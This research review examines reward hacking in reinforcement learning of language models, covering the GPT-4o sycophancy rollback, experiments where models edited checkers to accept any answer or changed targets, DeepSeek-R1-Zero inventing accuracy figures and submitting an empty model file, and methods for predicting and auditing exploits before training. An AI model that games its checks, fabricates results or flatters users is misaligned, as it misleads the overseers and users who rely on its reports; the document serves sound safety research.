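In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days after the rollout finished. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The company had earlier written that it focused too much on short-term feedback (quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, 2025).

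This fits the analysis by Shapira and colleagues. Changing the weights of several rewards can make the combined reward favor agreement, which can increase sycophancy even if the reference stays the same.

The case also shows how user approval can mislead a developer twice, in training and again in testing. Before release, OpenAI's offline evaluations generally looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the model. Such trials count thumbs-up ratings, the same kind of signal that the update had added to the reward. Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no deployment evaluation for sycophancy and released the update.

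OpenAI's account gives few details about the reference. It describes SFT on ideal responses written by people or existing models, followed by reinforcement learning, but gives no sycophancy rate for the SFT model or any other checkpoint. It also doesn't specify whether training used a KL penalty or how strong any penalty was.

The reference may have been only slightly sycophantic, with the new rewards greatly amplifying the behavior. Or it may already have been sycophantic, with the older reward suppressing the behavior until the update weakened that reward. The phrase "in check" hints at the second explanation, but the pressure toward agreement could have come from the other rewards. Comparing sycophancy rates on the same prompts for the SFT model and the GPT-4o version that OpenAI restored would help distinguish the two explanations.

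## Does real training inherit the reference's exploits or amplify them?

OpenAI's account leaves open whether training amplified GPT-4o's sycophancy or passed on what the reference already had. Researchers with open models can measure exploits before and after reinforcement learning, and their results conflict. In one study, exploits made up about the same proportion of rewarded responses throughout training. In another, a cheat that appeared in about 1% of the SFT examples became almost universal.

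Training inherits an exploit if the exploit's share of rewarded responses on each prompt stays at the reference's level, and amplifies it if that share goes up. When an exploit and an honest success earn the same reward, the exponential tilt leaves the share unchanged. A rising exploit rate alone doesn't show amplification, because training makes rewarded responses of every kind more common.

### Wrong programs that pass weak tests

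The most careful evidence for inheritance comes from *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026). The experiment uses MBPP, a public set of short Python tasks with about three tests each. Wrong programs sometimes pass all of these tests. A companion set, MBPP+, adds about 105 tests per task and catches many of these programs. A false positive here is a program that passes the original tests but fails the added ones. False positives look like ordinary attempts, but they count as exploits because they earn the reward despite being wrong.

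Zhang trained each model on the same 250 tasks under two conditions, changing only whether the reward came from the original tests or the extra tests. Each condition had five random seeds, and each run used GRPO for 400 steps with no KL penalty. The main model was Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct. Zhang repeated the procedure with deepseek-coder-1.3b-instruct and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct.

Before training, 15.3% of the main model's passing samples were false positives. With the original tests as the reward, the share was 14.5% in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last. The share also stayed flat in the Llama model and fell slightly in the DeepSeek model.

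The wrong programs also predated training. Zhang picked 11 tasks on which false positives kept earning rewards, each with its own characteristic wrong output, and compared false positives from the trained models with fresh ones from the same three models before reinforcement learning. On 9 of the 11 tasks, the characteristic output was at least as common before training as after. (Other ways of averaging give 7 or 10.) Training also did not settle on one successful trick. On the task with the most persistent false positives, all 55 programs that Zhang confirmed as wrong were different.

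The share of false positives did not grow, even though GRPO gave the model some incentive to produce more of them. When a false positive and a correct program appear in the same group of eight samples, both get the same score, so the update favors neither. But in 12–14% of the groups with any passing program, every passing program was a false positive, so the update reinforced only wrong code.

To check whether 400 steps were too few, Zhang ran the DeepSeek and Llama models for 800, with three seeds each. Zhang tested whether the proportion of groups in which only false positives passed grew over the run, and found no increase in either model. The test could reliably have detected a rise of about 3.4 percentage points for the DeepSeek model, but would have missed a rise of four points about 63% of the time for the Llama model.

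Models trained on the two rewards also ended up almost equally capable. Those trained on the original tests earned 8.4 percentage points more reward during training, but the main model's accuracy on new tasks was only 0.2 points lower than when it was trained with the extra tests (95% upper bound on the difference: 0.75 points). Zhang preregistered this comparison and the 800-step test. The search for the same wrong outputs in the untrained models was exploratory, so it deserves somewhat less weight.

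The extra tests are also imperfect. Zhang examined all 2,821 false positives that earned a reward in the main model's runs and confirmed only 48% as wrong, with an uncertainty range of 36% to 61%. Many of the others failed because of faults in the extra tests. For example, one task's tests took their expected answers from a buggy reference solution, so they rejected correct programs. Wrong programs therefore made up about 7% of the rewarded responses, and their share did not grow either.

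A further check, meant to detect changes too small to appear in the samples, compared how much training had raised the probabilities of false positives and of correct programs of similar length. It found no clear difference above 0.001 to 0.0024 nats per token. Over the maximum length of 640 tokens, however, a difference that small could still total 0.6 to 1.5 nats, enough to multiply the odds of a false positive by about 2 to 5, so the flat share of false positives among sampled programs is stronger evidence.

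These results are good evidence that a model trained against weak tests doesn't necessarily learn new errors. But they come from small models and short tasks, and the mistakes were specific to each task. None of the 250 tasks offered a shortcut that would have worked on the others.

### A cheat that takes over

*Countdown-Code* uses an arithmetic game in which the model must combine a few numbers into an expression that equals a target. The model receives one file with the problem and another with the function that checks the answer, and it returns edited versions of both. It can earn the reward by solving the problem, changing the target, or making the checker return "True" for any answer. The researchers can always tell real solutions from the two exploits by evaluating the expression against the original problem, and they kept that result out of the reward.

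Reinforcement learning was first applied directly to eight Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Only two, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, learned to cheat. The other six got better at the actual game. The loophole worked on every problem, but that alone was not enough to make most of these models exploit it.

The researchers then added an SFT stage before reinforcement learning, using 15,599 of o4-mini's examples, fewer than 200 of which were cheats. The models still almost never cheated after this stage, but several began cheating during reinforcement learning, often within 100 steps. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, which had not cheated without SFT, the cheating rate peaked at 80–90% during training. In the final evaluation, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct cheated 96% of the time when it always chose the most probable next token and 85% when it sampled normally.

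The cheats in the examples caused the model's cheating, not SFT itself. When the researchers removed those cheats and repeated the training of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, cheating stayed near zero.

Some models cheated little even after this SFT. Llama-3.1-8B hardly cheated, and the cheating rates of Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20%. The researchers suggest that size, architecture and pretraining data all matter. The effect of size is hard to judge from these runs, because they updated all the weights of the 3- and 4-billion-parameter models but trained the larger ones with LoRA, which adds a small set of new weights and leaves the original ones fixed.

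To see whether the resistant models had seen too few cheats, the researchers trained three 3-billion-parameter models on sets of 2,000 examples in which 5%, 10% or 20% were cheats. Llama-3.2-3B reached a cheating rate of about 80% with every mixture, though it took longest with 5%. Qwen2.5-3B leveled off at about 19% and Qwen2.5-Coder-3B at about 40% when 5% of the examples were cheats, but both ended between 45% and 52% when 10% or 20% were.

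The Llama results suggest that the proportion of cheats matters more than their number. The original set contained about 187 cheats and left Llama-3.2-3B below 20%, while the 10% set contained 200 and took it to 80%. The main difference was the number of honest examples, which was more than 15,000 in the original set and 1,800 in the 10% set. A developer who finds a few hundred cheats in an SFT dataset therefore can't judge the danger without knowing how many honest solutions it contains.

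### The form of the learned cheat

SFT also seems to determine which exploit the model learns. The table compares two models from *Countdown-Code* when each always chooses the most probable next token.

| | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Training | SFT, then reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning only |
| Cheating rate | 96.3% | 60.7% |
| Cheats that edit the checker | 100% | 0% |
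| Cheats that change the target | 0% | 100% |

In one problem, the models had to make 57 from 6, 83, 96 and 10. The smaller model tried a few combinations, found one that made 175, and changed the target to 175. The larger model found no solution and rewrote the checker to accept anything, as o4-mini had done in some of the examples the larger model had seen. The smaller model had seen no such examples, and its cheat was close to the work it was already doing. It is striking that the two models' methods didn't overlap at all, but the models also differ in size, so this comparison can't prove that the examples made the difference.

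The tendency carried over to other tasks. The researchers tested three of their models on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and showed them up to three of each problem's tests. They counted a solution as a cheat if it copied answers from the visible tests or returned a fixed value that happened to pass. Another language model, gpt-5-nano, classified the solutions, and its agreement with human reviewers was moderate to substantial. Among solutions that passed the visible tests, the share of cheats rose from 4% before any training to 41% afterwards in Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, and from 3% to 38% in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. In Qwen3-8B, it was still 3% after SFT and rose to 17% only after reinforcement learning.

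None of the examples showed this kind of cheat, so auditing the reference only for the cheats in its training data could miss others that appear on new tasks.

### A comparison between large models

Evidence from much larger models points toward amplification but can't establish it. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gave 13 models realistic jobs, such as searching logs and building data pipelines, in an environment where shortcuts were available. Two of the models, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, have 671 billion parameters and share an architecture and pretraining. After pretraining, DeepSeek trained V3 mainly by SFT, and R1-Zero by reinforcement learning directly from the pretrained model. V3 took a shortcut in 0.6% of its runs (95% interval 0.1–2.6%) and R1-Zero in 13.9% (10.0–18.5%). The gap was similar in all four groups of tasks.

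In one run, R1-Zero had to train and evaluate a small machine-learning model. It read the script that checked submissions and saw that the script never loaded the model file. It then invented plausible accuracy figures and submitted an empty file in place of the model.

Thaman calls the comparison observational because the two models differ in everything that followed pretraining. Thaman also did not test the pretrained model that R1-Zero started from, which is the most important measurement for the question of inheritance. Reinforcement learning may have raised the exploit rate from almost nothing to 13.9%. Or the pretrained model may already have taken shortcuts fairly often, in which case V3's later training removed a tendency that R1-Zero kept.

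Models trained with extensive reinforcement learning do not always exploit tasks frequently, either. In the same benchmark, OpenAI's o3 took shortcuts in 11.8% of its runs, while Claude Opus 4.5 took none on the standard tasks and took them in 1.2% of runs on harder versions.

### Exploit share and exploit rate

These studies conflict partly because they measure different things. Zhang mainly reports the exploit share, while the training results in *Countdown-Code* describe how often the model cheats. If the pass rate rises while the exploit share stays the same, Zhang's measure shows inheritance and the *Countdown-Code* measure shows amplification.

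Something similar may have happened in Zhang's longer runs on the Llama model. By one estimate, the exploit rate rose by 0.155 percentage points every 100 steps, or about 1.2 points over the whole run, while the exploit share did not rise. A second estimate was consistent with no change in the rate. In the main experiment, the rate and share could hardly diverge, because 400 steps of training improved the main model's accuracy on new tasks by less than 3 points.

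The difference in counting cannot explain the whole conflict, though. The HumanEval results from *Countdown-Code* count only solutions that passed the visible tests, so they are exploit shares, and they rose about tenfold in two models. Because these figures pool many problems, some of the increase could come from a change in which problems the models pass, as happens even under the ideal tilt. The other half of the evidence doesn't have this weakness.

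That evidence comes from the rate of honest solutions. Under the tilt, training multiplies the probability of every rewarded response to a prompt by the same factor, exp(1/β)/Z. No reward exceeds 1, so Z is at most exp(1/β) and the factor is at least 1. Honest successes therefore cannot become rarer on any prompt, however weak the penalty. But in the Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B runs, the rate of correct solutions fell as cheating took over, so both runs amplified the exploit in the strict sense. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct ended with at most 4% honest solutions, although the same model reached about 78% when its SFT data contained no cheats.

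The two models that learned to cheat without SFT are a less clear case. Their rate of correct solutions leveled off when cheating began, but did not fall. They may have cheated only on problems they could not solve, which is compatible with inheritance. If every rewarded response to a problem is a cheat, the exploit share on that problem is already 100% before training and can't rise. Distinguishing inheritance from amplification would require the exploit share on each problem before and after training.

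The measures explain some of the disagreement, but at least two models still show real amplification, which must have a cause that the tilt does not include.

### How training on one prompt changes the answer to another

Two such causes follow from the way training updates a model. The first acts within a single prompt. Training by policy gradient, the family of methods that includes GRPO, reinforces a response roughly in proportion to how often the model samples it. If two responses to a prompt both earn the reward, the more common one therefore receives more reinforcement. For a model with a separate adjustable score for every response, Li and colleagues give the rate at which the odds between them change:

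rate of change of log(p₁/p₂) ∝ (p₁ − p₂) · (1 − V)

where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of the two responses and V is the pass rate on that prompt. Under the tilt, this rate would be zero. Under the policy gradient, whichever response is ahead pulls further ahead, until nearly every attempt passes. On a task where the model tampers more often than it repairs the program, this effect increases the exploit share. Where repairs are more common, it reduces the share.

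The second cause is that a neural network uses the same parameters for every prompt. An update that makes tampering more or less likely on one task tends to have the same effect on similar tasks.

Suppose a model gives the same wrong answer to many prompts, and the verifier accepts that answer on some of them and rejects it on others. The policy gradient compares each reward with the average reward, which here equals the pass rate V. If V is the same on all prompts, the wrong answer earns 1 − V more than average where the verifier accepts it and V less than average where the verifier rejects it. Let P be the model's total probability of giving the answer, added up over the prompts, and let a be the fraction of P that falls on accepting prompts. If updates spread equally between all prompts, the net push on the answer is

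aP · (1 − V) − (1 − a)P · V = P · (a − V)

The answer becomes more common if a is greater than the pass rate and less common if it is smaller. Suppose the model gives the wrong answer equally often on 64 prompts and passes half its attempts. If 48 of the prompts accept the answer, a is 0.75 and the answer gains probability. If only 16 accept it, a is 0.25 and the answer loses probability because the rejections outweigh the rewards. Once the pass rate reaches 90%, an answer that 48 prompts accept also loses probability. If all 64 prompts accept an answer, a is 1, so this effect never makes that answer less common.

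The full version in the paper weights each pair of prompts by how strongly an update on one affects the other. It describes only one part of the interaction between prompts, and in a small test the effects it omits were about as large as the one it includes. In that test, it correctly predicted the direction of the total effect in 93% of cases averaged over prompts, but in only 70% of cases for individual prompts.

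### Sixty-four multiplication problems

Li and colleagues tested the idea in a setting small enough to calculate every probability exactly. A transformer with 101,706 parameters answered each of the 64 multiplication problems from 2 × 2 to 9 × 9 with one of the 100 two-digit strings. For each problem, the verifier accepted the correct product and one wrong string that was not the product of any of the problems, such as 97. The setups ranged from a different wrong string for every problem to the same one for all 64. An ordinary count of the verifier's false positives would be the same at both extremes.

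The researchers first trained the model on a mixture that included correct answers, random strings and a 3% share of wrong strings that the verifier accepts. The model was then right 44% of the time, and its exploit share averaged 0.128 across the problems. They then trained it on the verifier's reward with no KL penalty, using ten random seeds.

When each wrong string worked on only one problem, the exploit share fell from 0.128 to 0.025 and accuracy rose to 97%. When the same string worked on all 64 problems, the share ended at 0.160 and accuracy at 84%. Between these two cases, the share generally rose with the number of problems on which the string worked.

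The reduction at one end is reliable, but the increase at the other end is not. The 0.160 is an average over ten runs whose results ranged from 0.02 to 0.56. In half of them the share fell, and the median was 0.11, below the starting value. These results come from the smallest learning rate that brought the verifier's reward to within 0.001 of the best, a cautious choice because smaller steps change the share less. The learning rate controls the size of each update, and it turned out to matter a great deal:

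| Method | Learning rate | Change in exploit share, string works on one problem | Change in exploit share, string works on all 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact gradient | 0.0003 | −0.10 | −0.05 |
| Exact gradient | 0.001 | −0.10 | +0.03 |
| Exact gradient | 0.003 | −0.10 | +0.60 |
| Exact gradient | 0.01 | +0.21 | +0.87 |
| GRPO | 0.0003 | −0.10 | −0.03 |
| GRPO | 0.001 | −0.10 | +0.62 |
| GRPO | 0.003 | −0.08 | +0.87 |

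In every row, the string that works everywhere does better than the strings that work only once, but the learning rate determines whether the exploit share rises or falls. For the string that works everywhere, the exact-gradient runs at 0.001, 0.003 and 0.01 all ended with a verifier reward of practically 1. A developer watching that reward could not tell a run in which the exploit share barely changed from one in which exploits became dominant.

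To confirm that the shared parameters were responsible, the researchers gave each problem its own copy of the trained transformer and continued training the copies separately. The number of problems that accepted a string then made almost no difference. Even when every problem accepted the string, the exploit share fell by 0.09 and accuracy reached 96%.

The outcome also depended on where the starting policy already gave the wrong strings. In the main experiment, the first stage of training had taught the model to give each wrong string mainly on the problems that accepted it. In a second experiment, the researchers taught it to give one wrong string about equally often on every problem, then varied only which problems accepted that string. The string became less common even when half the problems accepted it, because the model also gave it on the other half and was marked wrong there. It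 became clearly more common only when every problem accepted it and the learning rate was higher.

The same setting shows a drawback of the KL penalty. When each string worked on only one problem, a penalty at β = 0.3 kept the exploit share at the reference's 0.128, as the tilt predicts. Training without the penalty would have cut the share to about 0.025. The penalty also lowered accuracy from 98% to 82%.

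The choice of which verifier errors to fix also matters. In another experiment, the starting model had learned one wrong string that the verifier accepted on every problem and a separate wrong string for each problem. The researchers then made the verifier reject one kind or the other, which corrected 64 errors either way. Rejecting the universal string led to higher accuracy than rejecting the problem-specific ones, by 8 points at a learning rate of 0.001 and 38 points at 0.003. Some of this gap came from effects within single prompts, since models without shared parameters still showed a gap of 6 points.

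### Can this reconcile the studies?

Li and colleagues suggest that the earlier studies may lie at different points on this scale. In Zhang's experiment, a wrong program passes one task's tests but would be useless on the others. In *Countdown-Code*, a checker that always returns "True" earns the reward on every problem. The theory predicts that cheating will grow in the second case, if the model produces the cheat at all. The push is proportional to P, so it is tiny when the cheat is very rare. This would explain why a few SFT examples made such a difference, and perhaps why six of the eight models did not cheat without them.

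The explanation fits Zhang's results less well. An exploit that works on only one prompt should become rarer, but the share of false positives stayed flat in two of the three models. This may be because the multiplication model gave each wrong string at least occasionally on problems where that string was marked wrong, whereas a model would almost never answer one programming task with its wrong solution to another. Training on other tasks would then not make that program less likely, and only the weaker effects within its own prompt would remain.

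Nobody has yet tested the explanation on a language model. In the multiplication experiment, two cheats count as the same only if their two digits match, while a real model can tamper in many ways that share a strategy. The researchers also planted the wrong answers during supervised training, so the model had no chance to discover one itself. Changing the learning rate alone could reverse the result in a model this small, so differences in optimizer settings could account for some of the gap between the larger studies.

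Li and colleagues propose estimating, from Zhang's training samples, how much of the model's probability for each kind of mistake falls on tasks that accept it. A more direct test would repeat the *Countdown-Code* training with the checker editable on only a few problems. If shared parameters are the cause, the same SFT model should learn to cheat when every problem has the loophole and mostly stop cheating when only a few do.

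## Can sampling the reference before training show which exploit will take over?

Before training starts, a developer can measure how often the starting policy produces each known exploit and how often the verifier accepts it. In one series of experiments, the product of these two rates identified which exploit a small model would learn first. The product predicts less reliably when the model will learn it, because the timing also depends on how the developer trains the model. Learning rate, shared parameters and chance all affect how far an exploit spreads during training.

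Testing the verifier alone does not show which exploit will take over. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained a model on mathematics using verifiers that included language-model judges. One judge, which they had fine-tuned to grade answers, was more accurate on a fixed set of answers than the model it was fine-tuned from. During training, the policy learned to exploit the fine-tuned judge but not the original judge, even though the original also accepted many nonsense answers when tested directly.

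### Exposure

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, offer the explanation that training can reinforce an exploit only when the policy produces it and the judge accepts it. They define an exploit's exposure as its frequency under the starting policy multiplied by the judge's false-positive rate, which is the share of problems on which the judge accepts the exploit as a correct answer. Multiplying exposure by the number of responses in a training step gives the expected number of rewards the exploit earns per step at the start of training. The exposures below are given as expected rewards per step.

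Their runs lasted 300 steps, with 256 responses per step. If the judge accepts an exploit 60% of the time, an exploit that appears in 2% of responses is rewarded about 3 times per step, while one that appears once in 10,000 responses is rewarded about 0.015 times per step, or about 5 times in the whole run. In the main experiment, exploits received between 234 and 804 rewards before they took hold. At these starting rates, the common exploit would reach 234 rewards after about 76 steps, and the rare one after about 15,000. Reinforcement makes both exploits more frequent and so shortens these times, but five rewards spread over 300 steps provide little reinforcement.

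### A test with planted exploits

The researchers used Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and 14 known kinds of exploit, 13 of them from Huang and colleagues. These include an answer of only "{", the words "Thought process:" with nothing after them, and a bare claim that the answer is correct. The model produced exploits by itself in only 19 of 174,760 responses. These would earn less than 0.03 rewards a step even if the judge accepted every one.

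Lyu and colleagues therefore planted the exploits during SFT. They took 2,000 of the model's own correct answers and replaced some with exploits, so that each exploit made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the examples. They rotated these doses across three versions of the dataset so that every exploit received each dose once. This Latin square design separates the two factors, because the dose affects how often the policy produces an exploit but not how often a judge accepts it. They then sampled 16 responses to each of 250 problems to measure the frequencies, and submitted each exploit as the answer to 471 problems to measure the false-positive rates.

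The main experiment had 36 GRPO runs, none with a KL penalty. Twenty-four runs covered every combination of four judges, three planted datasets and two difficulty levels. Nine more tested three additional judges on hard problems, and three used a policy with no planted exploits. An exploit counted as having taken hold when its share of test responses was at least five percentage points above its starting level in two consecutive evaluations.

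In all 12 runs where this happened, the first exploit to take hold was the one with the highest exposure. Ranking by false-positive rate alone would have identified it in 6 runs, and ranking by frequency alone in 2. In 5 runs, it had neither the highest false-positive rate nor the highest frequency. The policy with no planted exploits never learned one.

The false-positive rate did better at the broader task of telling exploits that would take hold from those that would not. In the 24 runs with the original four judges, when one exploit that took hold and one that did not were chosen randomly, the first had the higher exposure 97.4% of the time. The corresponding figures were 93.7% for the false-positive rate and 84.7% for frequency. The judge's ordinary accuracy did worse than guessing, at 37.9%. The 12 successes are also less independent than they look, because the runs started from only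 three policies.

The same measurements help explain the earlier result with the fine-tuned judge. That judge accepted "{" on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the original judge, and "Thought process:" on 61%, compared with 37%. On hard problems, exploits took hold in all three runs with the fine-tuned judge and in one of three with the original.

### Predictions recorded in advance

In ten more runs, Lyu and colleagues recorded their predictions before training. Six of these runs used policies with only two planted exploits, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the SFT data. They chose each pair so that exposure gave a different prediction from one of the two simpler measures. The table shows one run for each pair.

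| Planted exploits | Frequency | False-positive rate | Exposure | First to take hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim of authority | 2.1% | 61% | 3.3 | Yes |
| Unsupported explanation | 0.6% | 90% | 1.4 | |
| "{" | 2.5% | 69% | 4.3 | Yes |
| "Thought process:" | 0.7% | 86% | 1.5 | |
| Unsupported explanation | 1.4% | 90% | 3.2 | Yes |
| Fake system message | 1.9% | 30% | 1.4 | |

Exposure correctly predicted which exploit would take over in all six runs. The researchers had also predicted when each exploit would take hold, based on the main runs, where the number of steps this took was roughly inversely proportional to exposure. All six exploits took hold within the predicted 90% window, though earlier than its center.

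In the other four runs, a rule rejected one of the exploits to simulate a developer patching the judge. Exposure correctly predicted which exploit would take over in three of these runs, while the false-positive rate did so in none. Patching the exploit that had previously won delayed the first takeover by only 10 steps in one run and 20 in another, because a different exploit took its place. A developer would do better to fix several of the highest-ranked exploits at once.

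### Why only hard prompts led to exploitation

In the main experiment, exploits took hold only on hard problems, which the original model had solved in one or two of eight attempts, compared with five to seven for easy problems. The judges accepted exploits about equally often on hard and easy problems, so the difference comes from how much each reward was worth.

GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. If the judge accepts a fraction q of a group of eight, each accepted response gets an advantage of

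√(7(1 − q)/(8q))

and training reinforces the response in proportion to this number. In the first ten steps, the judges that could be fooled accepted 19–23% of responses to hard problems and 61–67% of responses to easy ones. The advantages were therefore 1.7–2.0 and 0.7–0.8, a difference of about 2.6 times.

Rejections also affect an exploit's probability. On average, an exploit gains probability only if the judge accepts it more often than the other responses in its group, much like the wrong strings in the multiplication experiment. An exploit with a 50% false-positive rate would gain probability on the hard problems and lose it on the easy ones. This also explains the one wrong prediction among the patched runs, where the exploit with the highest exposure had a false-positive rate of 30%, only slightly above the 26% of all responses that the judge was already accepting.

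Lyu and colleagues used this idea to build a second score. It replaces the false-positive rate with the difference between that rate and the average acceptance rate, and divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. The score ranked exploits that took hold above those that didn't 99.3% of the time. However, the hard and easy problems came from different mixtures of two datasets, so difficulty may not explain the whole gap.

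### Predicting when exploitation takes over

Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) studied timing in *SimHack*, using 325 GRPO runs on programming problems with Qwen3 models of 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. The 33 training recipes differed in the model, the order of the problems, the number of responses per problem, the learning rate and other settings. In most recipes, the model could write the function that tested its own code. In the others, it could pass by hard-coding answers to the examples in the prompt. The default KL penalty was weak, at β = 0.001.

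They defined onset as the first step at which at least half of the responses were hacks. Some policies that rarely hacked at first reached onset sooner than others that hacked more often at the start. The same starting policy also reached onset at very different times under different training recipes.

Their simulator predicts onset without running the full training. For each problem, it stores the probabilities of a correct response, a hack and anything else, estimated from samples of the starting policy. It then repeats three steps:

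1. It draws responses to the problems that the recipe schedules next.
2. It scores each response against the others for the same problem, as GRPO does.
3. It updates the probabilities on every problem, using effects learned from real training runs. A successful hack on one problem can therefore make hacking more likely on others.

Running the simulator many times gives a range of possible onset times. The researchers fitted it to ten runs of the smaller model under one recipe, then predicted onset times for the larger model under eight recipes and compared the predictions with ten real runs of each. The predicted median onset was off by 11.3% on average, and the rank correlation between predicted and real onsets was 0.85. Predicting from five real runs of each recipe instead gave an error of 23.5% and a correlation of 0.67.

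Both methods had zero error on one of the eight recipes, probably because its runs never reached onset and were all assigned the final step as their onset. Without that recipe, the simulator's error is still lower, at 12.9% compared with 26.9% for the other method.

The results also suggest ways to delay hacking. Hacking began earlier when easy problems came first, and also when more responses were sampled per problem. Deng and colleagues designed several other orderings and used the simulator to choose four. In real training, hacking began 96.6% later on average under these four than under four standard orderings. But the simulator has to be fitted to real runs from the same environment. The ten runs used for this took about 133 GPU-hours, compared with 49 for one run of the larger model, so the method saves computation only when a developer wants to compare several recipes.

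### Which exploit, and when

These findings are compatible because they make different comparisons. Exploits in the same run share a learning rate, a set of problems and a group size, so the one that collects rewards fastest at the start has a clear advantage. Across recipes, those settings also vary, so initial frequency is only one of several influences. *SimHack* still uses that frequency but measures it separately for each problem.

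Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), from a company that hosts reinforcement learning, shows both effects in a simpler setting. The researchers gave a 1-billion-parameter Llama model a hidden reward for using a particular word. When the task was to write a story about an ancient forest and only the word changed, rarer words generally took longer to appear in half of the responses:

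| Hidden word | Initial frequency | Steps to reach 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | 0.16% | More than 100 (48% at step 100) |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |

In another experiment, they changed the difficulty and scoring of the visible task instead. The hidden word took 38 to 77 steps to reach 50%, and it spread slowest when the model could still make steady progress on the visible task.

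Prime Intellect concludes that rarity only delays an exploit and never makes it safe. However, the experiment did not test anything rarer than 0.16%, and an exploit that needs 15,000 steps is no practical threat to a run of 300 steps. The experiment does show that a level of exposure that is safe in one setup may be unsafe in another. With 128 responses per step, "copper" started at about 0.4 rewards per step, whereas no exploit below 1.92 took hold in the main runs of Lyu and colleagues, who used a learning rate a hundred times lower.

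*Verifier Errors in RLVR* gives a theoretical reason why frequency is not enough. Under an idealized form of training with no KL penalty, the exploit share s increases exactly when

(g_H − g_C) · (g_C − g_N) + s · ‖g_H − g_C‖² > 0

Here g_H, g_C and g_N are the directions in which to change the model's parameters to make exploits, correct responses and rejected responses more likely. The second term is never negative, and it grows with the exploit share, so a common exploit has an advantage. The first term is positive if training toward correct responses and away from rejected ones also favors exploits over correct responses. If it is negative enough, even a common exploit becomes less likely relative to correct responses. Sampling the policy reveals the exploit share but not these directions.

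*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) also suggests that when an exploit takes hold depends on its relationship to honest work. The researchers gave a judge known biases by adding a bonus for features such as self-praise or certain words to an ordinary quality score. In the six runs where the policy learned to exploit the bias, it began doing so between step 68 and step 478. Exploitation began early when the biased feature was about as common in good responses as in bad ones, and late when it was more common in bad ones. The researchers measured this association during the first 60 steps, so it is an early warning rather than a forecast made before training.

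Exposure may also mislead when some exploits work on far more problems than others. In the *SimHack* environment with visible examples, wrong programs that happened to pass the examples were common at first and hard-coded answers were much rarer, but hard-coding came to dominate. The multiplication experiment suggests that this happened because the model can reuse hard-coding on many problems but each wrong program on only one. The exposure experiments did not test this difference, because all 14 of their exploits could be used on any problem.

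### What a clean sample can rule out

If n independent samples contain no exploit, the upper limit on the exploit's probability p is about 3/n, the value at which the chance of seeing none, (1 − p)ⁿ, is 5%. After 4,000 samples with no exploit, p could still be as high as 0.00075, which would mean about 58 occurrences in a run of 76,800 responses.

This was probably low enough in the exposure experiments. Even if the judge accepted every occurrence, the exploit would start with at most 0.19 rewards a step, a tenth of the lowest exposure from which any exploit took hold in the main experiment. In the runs with two planted exploits, some that took hold second started lower, at 0.9 to 1.5 rewards a step, but still well above 0.19. A run with more steps or a higher learning rate would need a larger audit. To show that an exploit should occur less than once in the run's 76,800 responses, a developer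 would need about 230,000 clean samples, three times as many.

Several samples from the same prompt also provide less information than the same number from different prompts. Suppose a training set has 2,000 problems, and the policy uses an exploit half the time on five of them and never on the rest. The exploit's average frequency is 0.00125, so 4,000 independent samples would almost certainly reveal it. But an audit that draws 16 responses to each of 250 random problems would miss all five problems about half the time. Drawing two responses to every problem also takes 4,000 responses, but would miss the exploit in only about one in a thousand audits.

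Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, developed a way to estimate the risk from prompts outside the sample. They measure the probability of a bad response to each sampled prompt, take the ten highest, and extrapolate to the highest probability in a much larger set. When they used 900 prompts to forecast dangerous chemical and biological answers among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. A similar method might help with training exploits, but they did not test this.

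Developers can also calculate the probability of a known exploit directly from the model, without waiting for it to appear in samples. Lyu and colleagues found that the total probability of each exploit's typical wordings worked as well as its sampled frequency. The calculation is harder when an exploit can take many forms.

EleutherAI, a nonprofit AI research group, tried to estimate rare exploit rates by starting the model's reasoning with text that leads toward an exploit, then correcting for how unlikely that text was. Early in training, the estimates were between 100 and 100,000 times too low. Most early exploits came from ordinary reasoning that never mentioned cheating, so the chosen starting text missed them. Four of the exploit types did not appear in samples from the early checkpoints, but their combined rate reached 44% by the end of training. The group used supervised training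 on other exploits instead of reinforcement learning, so the results show how misleading a zero count can be but not how often reinforcement learning would find such exploits.

### Exploits missing from the list

An audit that works from a list of exploits cannot rank one that is missing from the list. The training record will not reveal the omission either because, as *Verifier Errors in RLVR* shows, a record of the verifier's decisions would look the same if every accepted response were correct.

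The audit therefore needs a check of correctness that training does not use, such as a hidden answer key or a larger set of tests. Zhang used extra tests, and the audit scores computed before training closely tracked where false positives later earned rewards. Applying such a check to a random sample of accepted responses can find exploits that are not on the list if they are common enough to appear in it.

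Even a complete list would not predict everything that happens after the first takeover. In four of the runs with two planted exploits, one exploit was more frequent and the judge accepted the other more often. The more frequent exploit took hold first in all four, but the other had replaced it by step 300 in three of them.

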